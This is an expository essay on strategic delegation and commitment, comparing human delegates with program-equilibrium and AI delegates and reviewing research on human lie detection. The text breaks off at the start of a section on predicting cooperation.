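# Whether AI delegation is more observable than human delegation ever was

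## Why a delegate commits its principal only if others can see the instructions

Delegation means having someone else act in one's place. Shareholders let a manager set prices, a government sends an envoy to trade talks, an athlete has an agent negotiate a contract, and a user can now hand a purchase or a negotiation to an AI system. Economists call the person, firm or state being represented the principal. The delegate, human or AI, acts for the principal. The counterpart deals with the delegate and has to decide what to believe about it.

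People usually delegate to save time or to get skills they lack. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a less obvious reason. A principal can gain by limiting what the delegate may do. For example, a negotiator who has no power to concede sometimes gets a better deal than one who does. This works only if the counterpart can check the restriction before acting, in which case the restriction is called an observable commitment. Human delegation has rarely offered one. Koçkesen and Ok (2002) point out in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* that in most real transactions, outsiders cannot see the contract between principal and delegate.

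Software seems different from human delegates, at least in principle, because anyone who holds a program can open it, copy it and run it in advance. Some theorists conclude that AI delegates will make hidden delegation visible, and so let it commit the principal. Others answer that neural networks are opaque, random and sensitive to context, and that an outsider cannot confirm which system is running. Much of the disagreement is about what a counterpart needs to see, a question economists studied for decades with human delegates in mind.

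### Tying a delegate's hands

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, since the seller knows he would pay more rather than lose the house. So the buyer signs an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house.

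A delegate can commit a buyer just as the bet does. Suppose a board of directors has authorised an agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the agent gets the house for $16,000, unless the seller has already committed himself to $19,000, in which case there is no sale. Schelling calls the device "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller can see and understand it. If the limit is secret, the buyer loses the house whenever the seller holds out for $17,000, and gets nothing in return for that risk.

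A principal can bind a delegate either by giving it instructions or by choosing one whose interests differ from the principal's own. In Schelling's example, a private motorist who threatens to sue over a dented door is not very convincing, because going to court is expensive and he may never have another accident. His insurance company is more obviously obliged to carry out the threat, because it will face many more claims and has a reputation to protect. The counterpart needs to understand the insurer's incentives, which are fairly public, but doesn't need to read its instructions.

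Words alone don't establish either kind of tie. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observes that communicating a commitment takes evidence that it exists. A man can prove he has a loaded gun by showing it, but not by saying so, which is why he can make a threat by telephone but can't prove during the call that he is armed.

### Two firms and one order

A small market shows how much visibility matters. Two firms make the same good at no cost. If they make q₁ and q₂ units, the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂, so the first firm earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂). For any given q₂, its profit is largest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2, which game theorists call the firm's best response. When each firm's output is a best response to the other's, neither can gain by changing its own output alone, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In this market, the equilibrium is 4 units each, so the price is 4 and each firm earns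 16.

Now the first owner hires a delegate and orders it to make 6 units. The rival can read the order, and nobody can change it. The rival's best response is to make 3 units, so the price falls to 3, the owner earns 18 and the rival earns 9. Six is the owner's best order because the rival responds to any order q₁ by making (12 − q₁)/2 units, which means the owner earns q₁(12 − q₁)/2, and this peaks at q₁ = 6. Economists call an owner who moves first while the other side adapts a Stackelberg leader.

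But if the rival makes 3 and cannot see the order, the owner does better by ordering 4.5 instead of 6, which raises the price to 4.5 and his profit to 20.25.

| Situation | Owner's output | Rival's output | Price | Owner earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delegate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Visible order for 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Rival trusts the owner, who secretly orders 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |
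| Rival foresees the secret order | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

A rival who can do this arithmetic will expect 4.5 and make 3.75 instead of 3. The owner's best reply to that is 4.125, the rival's reply is about 3.94, and the replies converge to 4 each, where the firms began. If an honest owner orders 6 but cannot show it, the rival makes 4, the price drops to 2, and the owner earns 12, less than if he had never hired anyone.

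*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models the full version, in which both firms have managers and the owners choose how to pay them. A manager's bonus depends partly on profit and partly on sales revenue. Rewarding sales makes the manager act as if production cost less than it does, so he produces more, and a rival manager who knows about the bonus produces less. Each owner therefore has a reason to reward sales, but when both do, both earn less. In a market with price 16 − q₁ − q₂ and a cost of 4 per unit, which leaves the same margins as the example above, the paper's formulas put 40% of the weight in each manager's bonus on profit and 60% on sales. Each firm makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52, instead of the 16 it would earn if both bonuses depended only on profit.

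When firms sell differentiated products and compete on price, the result reverses. Owners pay their managers to hold sales down, each manager raises prices knowing the other will follow, and both firms earn more at their customers' expense. Visible delegation can therefore change the outcome, but whether the change benefits the principals depends on the game.

All of this assumes that managers know one another's contracts. Fershtman and Judd defend the assumption by arguing that firms rarely change such contracts, that managers who meet repeatedly would learn each other's incentives, and that every owner wants his manager's incentives to be common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on). The last argument explains only part of what the owner wants. In the duopoly, he wants the rival to believe the order is for 6, but once the rival believes it, he wants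 to order 4.5. The argument from repetition also doesn't quite fit their model, in which, as they acknowledge, the managers play only once. The argument that contracts rarely change is the strongest of the three, but it is a claim about how firms behave, and the model doesn't guarantee it.

### Hidden contracts and secret changes

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that a contract outsiders cannot see cannot commit anyone, as far as Nash equilibrium outcomes go, if two conditions are common knowledge. First, some contract solves the standard agency problems of motivating a delegate and sharing risk with him. Second, the principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort. As Koçkesen and Ok explain, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are then the same with hidden delegation as without it, so in a game with only one such equilibrium, such as the duopoly, hidden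 delegation does not change the outcome.

The counterpart cannot respond to a contract it doesn't see, so the principal takes the counterpart's behaviour as given and writes the contract that does best against it. He would solve the same problem if he were playing in person. Katz adds that his conditions will typically fail, and that terms the principal writes only to motivate the delegate or share risk may then commit the delegate as a side effect, even though nobody outside can read them.

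Publishing the contract does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose the owner in the duopoly publishes the order to make 6, and the rival plans to make 3 in response. Before production starts, the owner and the delegate privately change the order from 6 to 4.5. This gives them 2.25 of extra profit to share, so neither has a reason to refuse. A rival who suspects such a change ignores the published order, and each firm makes 4 again. Schelling had already noticed this problem in his house example, where the seller can find the third party to the bet and offer a modest sum to have the buyer released.

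Gerratana and Koçkesen's slides, *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, describe a firm that wants to deter a newcomer from entering its market. The firm signs a contract promising a third party an extra payment if it ever lets a newcomer in without a fight. Fighting then costs the firm less than giving in, so the newcomer stays out. But if a newcomer enters anyway, the firm and the third party both do better by scrapping the contract and splitting the money the fight would have cost. If they can freely do so, the firm cannot credibly threaten to fight in every case. For the threat to work, something must hinder renegotiation, such as the third party lacking information that the firm has.

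*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies two principals who announce contracts publicly but can always revise them in secret, with delegates who hold private information about themselves. In their model, an announcement can still commit a principal, depending on whether the delegates' actions reinforce one another (as price rises do) and on how each side's actions directly affect the other principal. The possibility of renegotiation is crucial to the commitment that does arise.

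The counterpart learns little from reading the contract on the day of signing if the principal and delegate can renegotiate the next day. It needs grounds to believe that the same terms still hold when the delegate acts.

### What a counterpart can observe

So far, "seeing the delegate's instructions" has covered the four things below. In practice, a counterpart might observe any of them without observing the rest.

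| What the counterpart observes | In the duopoly | With an AI delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or incentives | The order for 6 units, or the manager's bonus formula | The written instructions it runs under, or the rewards that shaped it in training |
| Policy: the full rule from every situation to an action, or to the odds of each action | What the manager would make at each level of demand and of rival output | What the system would do, or how likely it is to do it, for every input it might receive |
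| Coming action | 6 units this season | The offer it is about to send |
| Identity: whether the delegate on show is the one acting | Whether the manager with that contract runs the factory | Whether the system the counterpart inspected is the one that replies |

In the duopoly the first three are nearly the same, because the order is a single number and the delegate obeys it. Real principals seldom want that. Fershtman and Judd note that when demand is uncertain, an owner would not fix a quantity in advance, because he wants the manager to react to conditions the owner cannot see. The owner instead gives the manager an incentive and leaves him to work out the rest. A rival who reads the bonus formula has to infer the policy from it, and that inference is reliable only if the manager understands the formula and cares about the money. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*,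 find that the benefits of hidden delegation depend on whether the principal uses orders or incentives, whether the game repeats, and how likely the counterpart is to observe the delegation.

Knowing what a delegate will do can be much less useful than knowing the policy it follows. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues describe a divorce in which each spouse does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, although both would prefer a peaceful settlement to a fight (a prisoner's dilemma). Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know one another's type. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they settle, and neither gains by switching, because the other side's lawyer would then become aggressive. But if the wife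 knew only that her husband's lawyer was going to cooperate, and took that as fixed, she should hire a tough one. She has a reason to cooperate only if she knows that his lawyer's cooperation depends on hers. Program equilibrium, a stable outcome among computer programs that read each other, extends this idea.

Threats widen the gap further, because the part of the policy that matters may never show up in behaviour. Koçkesen and Ok use a game in which one player proposes a split, either $5 for himself and $1 for the other player or the reverse, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. A second player acting for himself will accept $1 rather than nothing, so he is offered $1. If the proposer can see that the second player has hired a delegate who earns her fee only by refusing low offers or accepting high ones, he offers $5 and the delegate accepts. Someone who watched a hundred such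 deals would see only acceptances, although the proposers offered $5 because the delegate would have refused $1.

In the same game, the proposer can learn something about a delegate's contract from the fact that she was hired. If he sees the delegate but not her contract, there is an equilibrium in which he assumes she will probably take the low offer, which makes hiring her pointless. Koçkesen and Ok find that belief unreasonable, because no one would pay a delegate to accept $1 that they could have accepted themselves. They argue that the proposer infers a tough contract and offers $5. The argument is decent when hiring takes money and thought, but it is much weaker when people delegate out of habit with almost no expense or thought, as they may with software.

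A principal's own knowledge of the delegate creates no commitment. The owner who secretly orders 6 knows his delegate's instructions perfectly and earns 12. A principal may also know less than outsiders do. In Fershtman and Judd's model, the owners see only sales and profits, after the fact, while the rival managers see demand, costs and each other's contracts before they choose.

An auditor stands between the two. Schelling mentions a buyer who proves his income by showing the other side books that a reputable firm has audited, and he later discusses a mediator who can vouch for the players' statements to each other. In such a case the counterpart receives the auditor's word, and its value depends on the auditor's reputation, on which of the four things the auditor examined, and on whether anyone could have changed them since.

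Not everyone wants to be observable. Schelling's example is the secret ballot, which works because secrecy is compulsory. If a voter could prove how he voted, he could sell his vote, and a thug could force him to vote a certain way.

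## The case that software delegates can be opened and read

Optimists about AI delegation argue that a rival has to infer a manager's policy from the bonus formula in a contract, whereas a program's code is what runs. Someone who has all the code therefore has the delegate's whole policy, at least in principle. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traces the idea to the computer pioneer John von Neumann, who described a program as both a set of instructions for a machine and a file that programs can read and compare.

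People can do several other things to a program that they cannot do to a person.

| | Software delegate | Human delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The code determines every response, or its odds | A contract leaves the person to interpret it |
| Copying | The counterpart can hold an exact duplicate | Nobody has a duplicate to examine |
| Rerunning | The same input and random numbers give the same output | A second rehearsal differs, if only because the person remembers the first |
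| Resetting | Restoring the saved state removes all trace of a test | People remember a test and may prepare for the next one |
| Ruling out an action | The programmer can leave the action out | Law and contracts can only attach a penalty to it |

Copying is the least controversial of these. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats easy duplication as a basic fact about software-based AI. The last row follows *Markets and Computation*, which argues that a rule in a computer system can make a violation impossible, while human law can only penalise it. Schelling's house buyer had to make a higher price unattractive to himself by betting $5,000 that he wouldn't pay more than $16,000. A buying program with no code for offering more than $16,000 wouldn't need the bet, provided the seller could read the program and be sure it was the one making the offers.

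### A Prisoner's Dilemma played by programs

The divorce in the previous section was a Prisoner's Dilemma without numbers. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Players who choose for themselves both defect, and each earns 1.

Now suppose each player sends a program that takes the other program's code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Tennenholtz defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one per player, in which no player can earn more by sending a different program while the others keep theirs.

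One such program, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players send it, both earn 3. Here is what a player can get by sending various programs against it:

| Program sent | What CliqueBot does | Sender earns |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of CliqueBot | Cooperates | 3 |
| A program that always defects | Defects | 1 |
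| A program that always cooperates | Defects | 0 |
| CliqueBot with one extra space in its text | Defects | 1 |

CliqueBot works like the flexible lawyer in the divorce, except that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Any other program earns at most 1 against it, so when both players use CliqueBot, neither gains by switching, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium when the players send programs.

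The construction is older than its name. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls his version MIRROR, and adds in a note that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result independently in an unpublished article of 1984. Howard was following a suggestion by the game theorist K. G. Binmore, who wanted to study players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads (a Gödel number encodes a whole program as a single number). Howard imagines a tournament of masked players who cannot recognise one another as individuals but can read one another's programs. Five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other entrant once. With the payoffs above, each MIRROR earns 17 and each defector 9. (Howard's own payoffs are slightly different and give 13 and 9.)

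To recognise a copy of itself, a program needs its own text, which seems to require a text that contains itself. Howard solves this by writing the instructions once and then again in quotation marks. The program checks that the first part of its opponent matches the quoted text, and that the rest is that same text in quotation marks. His appendix does this in 37 lines of BASIC. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) credits both McAfee and a 1998 work by Ariel Rubinstein with discussing such self-reproducing programs in theory. *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) studies players whose algorithms are common knowledge, and shows that they can act rationally if the games and the opponents' algorithms meet certain conditions.

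Tennenholtz wrote with internet commerce in mind, including the simple programs that bid for users on eBay, and extended the result well beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his construction, all the players send the same text, which lists what each player should do and how to punish anyone whose text differs. The worst punishment available holds a player to a minimum payoff, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least this minimum, as long as the players could reach it by choosing independently, possibly at random. Economists call such results folk theorems.

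Some of these outcomes are quite unfair. Suppose the common text makes the first player always cooperate and the second defect half the time. The first player earns 1.5 on average and the second earns 4, but the first still has no reason to send a different program, because the punishment would leave him with 1.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the theory from programs to conditional commitments of any kind, including those made through lawyers and newspaper advertisements. Such commitments can be circular. If two shops each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. To avoid this, they make each device respond to the other device rather than to its final action, and admit only devices that give a definite result against every possible opponent. They also let each player decline to commit and play the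 original game. In a market where a firm earns 10 alone but 1 if a rival also enters, the devices can run a joint lottery over which firm enters, so that each firm earns 5 on average.

This theory applies to lawyers as well as code, so the case for AI delegates depends on the further claim that software meets the theory's conditions better than people do.

### Why an exact match is too strict

Howard noticed that anyone can add a few spaces to CliqueBot and get a new program that recognises its own copies but defects against the original. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, object that two communities could each write a slightly different CliqueBot, and the two versions would defect against each other. If two firms bought AI delegates from different developers, the programs would never match.

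Howard suggests comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs that differ elsewhere could then cooperate, but the text of that subroutine would still have to be identical. Human negotiators don't need to be identical to reach a deal, and a counterpart mostly cares how a delegate will behave. Later constructions therefore check behaviour instead of text.

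### Programs that search for a proof

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It reads its opponent's code and searches for a mathematical proof, at most k characters long, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Mihály Bárász and co-authors studied similar programs in 2014, but theirs had unlimited time and memory for the search.

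Nobody can exploit DUPOC, assuming its proof system proves only true statements. It cooperates only when it has a proof that the other side will cooperate, so it never gets 0, the payoff for cooperating while the other side defects. Against a program that always defects, it finds no such proof and defects.

What happens when two copies of DUPOC meet is less clear. Each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, and the other is in the same position. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, and around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect. In fact they cooperate, as long as k is large enough. The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about statements that would become true if someone proved them. It takes four steps:

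1. Construct a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both programs will cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for building such sentences.
2. Suppose S has a proof. A proof is something a program can check, so the programs can establish that S has one. Together with S itself, this gives a proof that both programs will cooperate.
3. A proof of cooperation is exactly what makes the two programs cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs will cooperate. But that is just what S states, so this reasoning proves S.
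4. Now that S has a proof, it follows from S that both programs will cooperate. The whole argument is itself a proof of cooperation, and if it fits within k characters, both programs find it.

Neither copy has to move first, and two DUPOCs with different code can also cooperate. Programs that act randomly can cooperate too. Critch and colleagues describe a version that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. If q is 0.95, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

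CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is a more generous program, but it can do worse. The same four steps work with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so two copies of CUPOD find a proof that they will defect, and they defect. Two principals with such delegates would do better if neither delegate could read the other. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to adopt DUPOC-like policies first.

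They left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, but guessed that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues confirmed this for the proof system they use. CUPOD is DUPOC with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, and in their system this exchange turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it must defect, so it earns 5 and CUPOD earns 0.

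DUPOC also gives principals a reason to send readable delegates, because it treats even a cooperative program like a defector if the program's code is too tangled for DUPOC to prove anything about it. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage. They suggest that a few DUPOCs could change the behaviour of a whole population, but leave the conditions for this as an open problem. Simulations by Duclaux and colleagues offer some support. They used populations of eight kinds of program, in which programs that earn more become more common, and every population ended in full cooperation. With a larger library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. These results depend on which programs were included, and every program in the simulations could read its opponent's true code.

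### Programs that run each other

A program could also run a copy of its opponent to see what happens. Howard considered this and saw that if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 remedy is to give the program a small chance of cooperating without simulating its opponent. The rest of the time, it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does in the simulation. Suppose the chance is 5%. When two copies meet, one simulates the other, which usually simulates the first in turn, and so on. At every level there is a 5% chance that the program simply cooperates, so the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. Each program above then copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate and earn 3. A program that always defects benefits only when its opponent cooperates without simulating it, and earns 0.05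 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average. Against such a program, Oesterheld's earns 0.95 on average, slightly less than the 1 it would earn by defecting every time.

This works between programs written by strangers, since two programs that act the same get the same treatment. As Cooper and colleagues point out, it also works on an opponent whose code nobody can interpret, because all it needs is a copy that it can run. For neural networks this is a real advantage over proofs, and a person offers nothing comparable. (Some theorists also study games in which one side pays to simulate the other.)

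With more than two players, the simulations may never end. A program with two opponents to simulate starts 1.9 new simulations on average, and each of those starts 1.9 more. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which the programs use to limit how deep the simulations go. Simulation can then support any feasible outcome that leaves every player strictly better off than the punishment would. They also prove that no simulation-based program can reach every outcome Tennenholtz's theorem allows without the shared stream. So the principals would need to share a source of random numbers as well as exchange code.

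### What the theorems assume

All of these results assume that the program shown to the counterpart is the one that runs. In Tennenholtz's model, the players hand their programs to a shared computer, which runs exactly what it receives. Critch and colleagues assume that each side has full visibility into the other's true operating procedures. If a principal could show the counterpart CliqueBot and then run a program that always defects, he would earn 5 and leave the counterpart with 0. Reading CliqueBot's code would not protect the counterpart, because a different program would be running.

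The same goes for changes after the inspection. The duopolist in the previous section published an order for 6 units and then secretly changed it to 4.5, and a principal who can edit a program after showing it has the same temptation. Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose each player can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the player wants. If neither player randomises over programs, the possible outcomes are exactly those of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. Katz reached much the same conclusion about hidden contracts between people. Software avoids this result only if something prevents the swap, and these models assume that something does.

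The inspector also needs to see the whole program. Howard counts any stored data a program uses as part of the program, so a delegate that remembers earlier deals is no longer quite the one the counterpart read before them. For an AI delegate, the equivalent of the whole program is the deployed configuration, which consists of its weights (the learned numbers that determine how a neural network computes), hidden instructions, memory, tools and sampling settings.

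Finally, the counterpart must be able to analyse the code it has. Tennenholtz avoids the difficulty by using a simple language without loops, in which every program finishes. DUPOC's search is much more demanding, and if it tries every possible text in alphabetical order, the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues expected smarter searches to make DUPOC practical on an ordinary computer, but left that as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues still describe the full search as impractical, and prove what each program would do instead of running it.

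Unequal computing power can also make transparency one-sided. Howard imagines a program on a fast computer that always has time to predict a slower program's move and then copies it. The slower program's best response is to cooperate. In the mixed population he describes, every program cooperates with the fast one, while slow programs of different types defect against each other, so the fast program earns the most. Transparency between a large firm's delegate and a consumer's may be just as lopsided, even if each side publishes all its code.

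And nobody can yet work out what some short programs will do, even when all their code is visible. One of Duclaux and colleagues' programs searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It therefore cooperates with DUPOC. But to prove this, DUPOC has to prove that the search will fail. Whether a short enough proof exists is tied to an unsolved problem in mathematical logic, so nobody yet knows whether DUPOC cooperates in return, even though the code determines the answer.

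### From toy programs to neural networks

The programs in these theorems are a few lines long, and people wrote them to be analysed. An AI delegate today is usually a large neural network, produced by training rather than written line by line. Cooper and colleagues concede that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will output. Without a proof, DUPOC would defect against the network, however reliably the network cooperates.

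Critch and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that their results don't strictly require formal proofs. On their account, an agent needs to be able to derive beliefs from other beliefs, represent those derivations, and keep track of how much effort they take. They expect systems with very general reasoning abilities to have these capacities, so they think the results may carry over to them. This is plausible, but these capacities belong to the system doing the reading and don't make the network it reads any easier to understand. A merely probable belief also may not rule out exploitation the way a proof does.

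The theorists are also modest about applications. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues listed mutual simulation and transparency as a direction for research. Duclaux and colleagues' paper strengthens the mathematics with about 159,000 lines of machine-checked proof, most of which AI systems wrote. But they acknowledge that much work remains before anyone can apply the theory to AI safety in realistic settings, especially in extending it from toy programs to large language models. They expect help from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal computations do. If researchers could identify the parts of a model that govern whether it cooperates, other agents might be able to condition their own behaviour on those parts.

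## The case that people are easier to read than neural networks

Anni Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, argues that AI systems built by large-scale training could be worse than people at showing one another what they intend. She wrote the essay around 2020 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving advanced AI. She focuses on how future AI systems would deal with each other and says little about whether a human could trust one.

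Her argument compares networks with people, so it depends partly on how well people read each other. Psychologists have measured this many times, and people usually do only a little better than chance.

### Opaque like brains, and less alike

Leskelä defines an agent's commitment ability as the extent to which others can form a picture of its future behaviour that matches the agent's own. By this definition, a buyer who really won't pay more than $16,000 has little commitment ability if the seller can't tell him from a bluffer.

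Leskelä thinks most AI progress now comes from training larger systems in more complex environments, and much less from understanding how thinking works. If that continues, even systems far more capable than people may be "hacky and opaque similarly to human brains", and may understand each other about as poorly as people do. Early writers on AI safety often assumed instead that advanced AI would have a compact, orderly design, so that two systems could check each other's source code.

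AI systems could also be worse than people at reading each other, because they may have less in common. A seller who watches a buyer check the time and skip the small talk can guess that the buyer is in a hurry, partly because he has been in a hurry himself. All humans share an evolutionary history, and Leskelä describes them as strongly adapted for social coordination. AI systems trained by different developers using different methods might have neither advantage. Leskelä credits the AI researcher Richard Ngo with the point that people could therefore be much better at credibility and honesty than independently trained AI systems.

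Delegation doesn't obviously make an AI system's threats more credible. Suppose a system wants to threaten a price war against any newcomer to its market, but newcomers don't believe it because they can't read its intentions. It could send a delegate that cares only about keeping newcomers out, so carrying out the threat would be in the delegate's interest. But if the delegate has the same kind of network and differs only in its incentives, newcomers will find those incentives just as hard to confirm as the principal's intentions. As Leskelä notes, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer had already pointed out in 2019 that the step that commits a delegate to its new incentives must itself be credible.

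A human manager is no more transparent than the owner who hires him. But his bonus formula is written down, and a rival who gets hold of it can work out roughly what he will do. A trained network's incentives are somewhere in its weights. To get around this, Leskelä suggests training a delegate for one particular negotiation while the counterpart watches. She doubts that this would be enough, because somebody has to carry out the deal afterwards, and that probably takes a more general system whose training nobody watched.

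She also sees some reasons for optimism. Highly capable systems might understand intelligence well enough to rebuild themselves in a more readable form, and they would have a motive to do so if trust brought them more trade. In that case, AI systems would be poor at making commitments at first but become good at it later. But a system could start something harmful before it rebuilt itself, and an inspection of the new version wouldn't find it.

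The essay offers no measurements, and Leskelä words most of these claims as possibilities. The claim about unlikeness also looks weaker now than it did in 2020, because many AI delegates run on a few commercial models with broadly similar designs, trained on much of the same human writing. Two principals who rent the same model have delegates that are more alike than any two people, although their hidden instructions and memories may differ. Leskelä expects systems to understand each other better if copies become common, but this similarity doesn't much help a human counterpart understand them.

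### Replies from the essay's readers

Leskelä also published the essay on a forum, as *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, where several readers objected. One reader imagines two neural networks of roughly human intelligence that give each other their code. Neither can tell from inspecting the other's network that it plans a betrayal, but each can run the other in invented situations where it would gain from betrayal and see what it does. A negotiator can only ask a human delegate what he would do if his client told him to break the deal, and the delegate will know why the negotiator is asking.

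Another reader thinks that an advanced AI could probably verify another AI's commitment by examining its network, since scrutiny may be easier than concealment. Leskelä agrees that a lot depends on which is easier, but neither has evidence on the question. Interpretability research is the obvious place to look for it. The reader also suggests that an agent could commit in advance to using a particular network, for example through a blockchain, so that it couldn't switch networks after the inspection.

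The reader also questions one of Leskelä's comparisons. She cites the worm *C. elegans* to show that even a much more capable mind may fail to understand a network. The worm has only 302 neurons, and researchers have spent years trying to emulate its functions from a map of the neurons' connections, with limited success. The reader's impression is that biologists have the map but not the strengths of the connections, so nobody can run the worm's network. If so, the comparison fails for AI, because a model's weights are the strengths of its connections, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

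### How well people spot a lie

If evolution has made people good at judging one another, they should be able to tell when someone lies to their face. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgements*, combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 messages. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 messages from 16 strangers. About half the messages were lies, and the typical message lasted 52 seconds. The judges had no special training and no aids such as a polygraph.

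People judging whether messages were truthful were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truthful messages but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. *In their own words*, a paper on victims of fraud, calls this tendency sensible, since most people tell the truth most of the time. It is less sensible in a negotiation, where the other side's delegate may gain from bluffing.

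An average accuracy of 54% at detecting lies is statistically solid but not much use. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* points out that the result is too far above chance to be luck, and that researchers can make the same ability sound poor or respectable by changing the reporting scale. In practice, a counterpart cares whether reading the other person's face would change a decision.

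Suppose the buyer's delegate in Schelling's house example says he has no authority to go above $16,000. Suppose also that half of the delegates who say this are bluffing and would pay $19,000, and that the house is worth $12,000 to the seller if he keeps it. If the seller holds out for $19,000, he gets it from a bluffer but loses the sale if the delegate is honest, so holding out pays only if the chance of a bluff is above 57%. In Bond and DePaulo's data, when people judged equal numbers of lies and truths, 56% of the messages they called lies were lies, as were about 46% of those they called true. So the seller should take the $16,000 even if the delegate looks like a liar. At other prices his impression could matter, but only if the break-even chance of a bluff is between about 46% and 56%.

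People who lie for a living may be harder to read than most, but there is less evidence that people who catch liars for a living are better at spotting lies. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo compared, people found planned lies harder to detect than unplanned ones, and a delegate nearly always has time to prepare. In 19 studies, police officers, judges, auditors and other professionals did no better than ordinary people at judging the same messages. The same two psychologists later looked for individuals with a gift for detecting lies. The best scores were about 75%, but Science News reports in *Lie defectives* that guessing would produce a top score at least that high among so many people.

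That later analysis covered 12,704 judges. According to *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, it found that judges differ very little in their ability to tell lies from truths, and that speakers differ more in how honest they seem and how easily others catch them lying. This favours the principal, because a firm can choose a negotiator who seems honest, but its counterpart gains little by hiring a better judge of character.

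*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) says these poor results could be because people look for the wrong signs or because liars give off very few. If the first explanation were right, training could help a lot. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) supports the second. It reviews several decades of experiments and finds no reliable non-verbal sign of lying, and it quotes an earlier analysis of 116 studies which concluded that "the looks and sounds of deceit are faint". It adds that psychologists published 206 papers on deception in 2016 alone, so somebody would probably have found a reliable sign by now if there were one.

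In Bond and DePaulo's comparison of media, people who watched a silent video of a speaker judged correctly whether the speaker was lying 50.5% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. People who read a transcript did better than that, and about as well as people who could both see and hear the speaker. Most of the useful information in these experiments therefore seems to come from the words. This evidence suggests that people who negotiate with an AI delegate by text lose very little by not seeing a face.

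Speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked less truthful whether or not they were lying, so honest delegates can be misread too. A delegate who really has no authority above $16,000, and who will lose his fee if the sale fails, may look more like a bluffer than someone who doesn't care about the outcome.

A defender of human transparency can fairly object that these are mostly trivial lies by strangers. Familiarity does help a little: accuracy rose from 52% to 56% when judges had seen the speaker beforehand. But Bond and DePaulo excluded experiments in which speakers and judges already knew each other, so their figures don't show how well a negotiator can read someone he has dealt with for ten years. They do report in their discussion that studies of long-term acquaintances and of high-stakes lies also gave results within a few points of 50%.

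### Predicting whether a stranger will cooperate

A counterpart mostly wants to know what a delegate will do, and people are somewhat better at predicting that than at catching lies.

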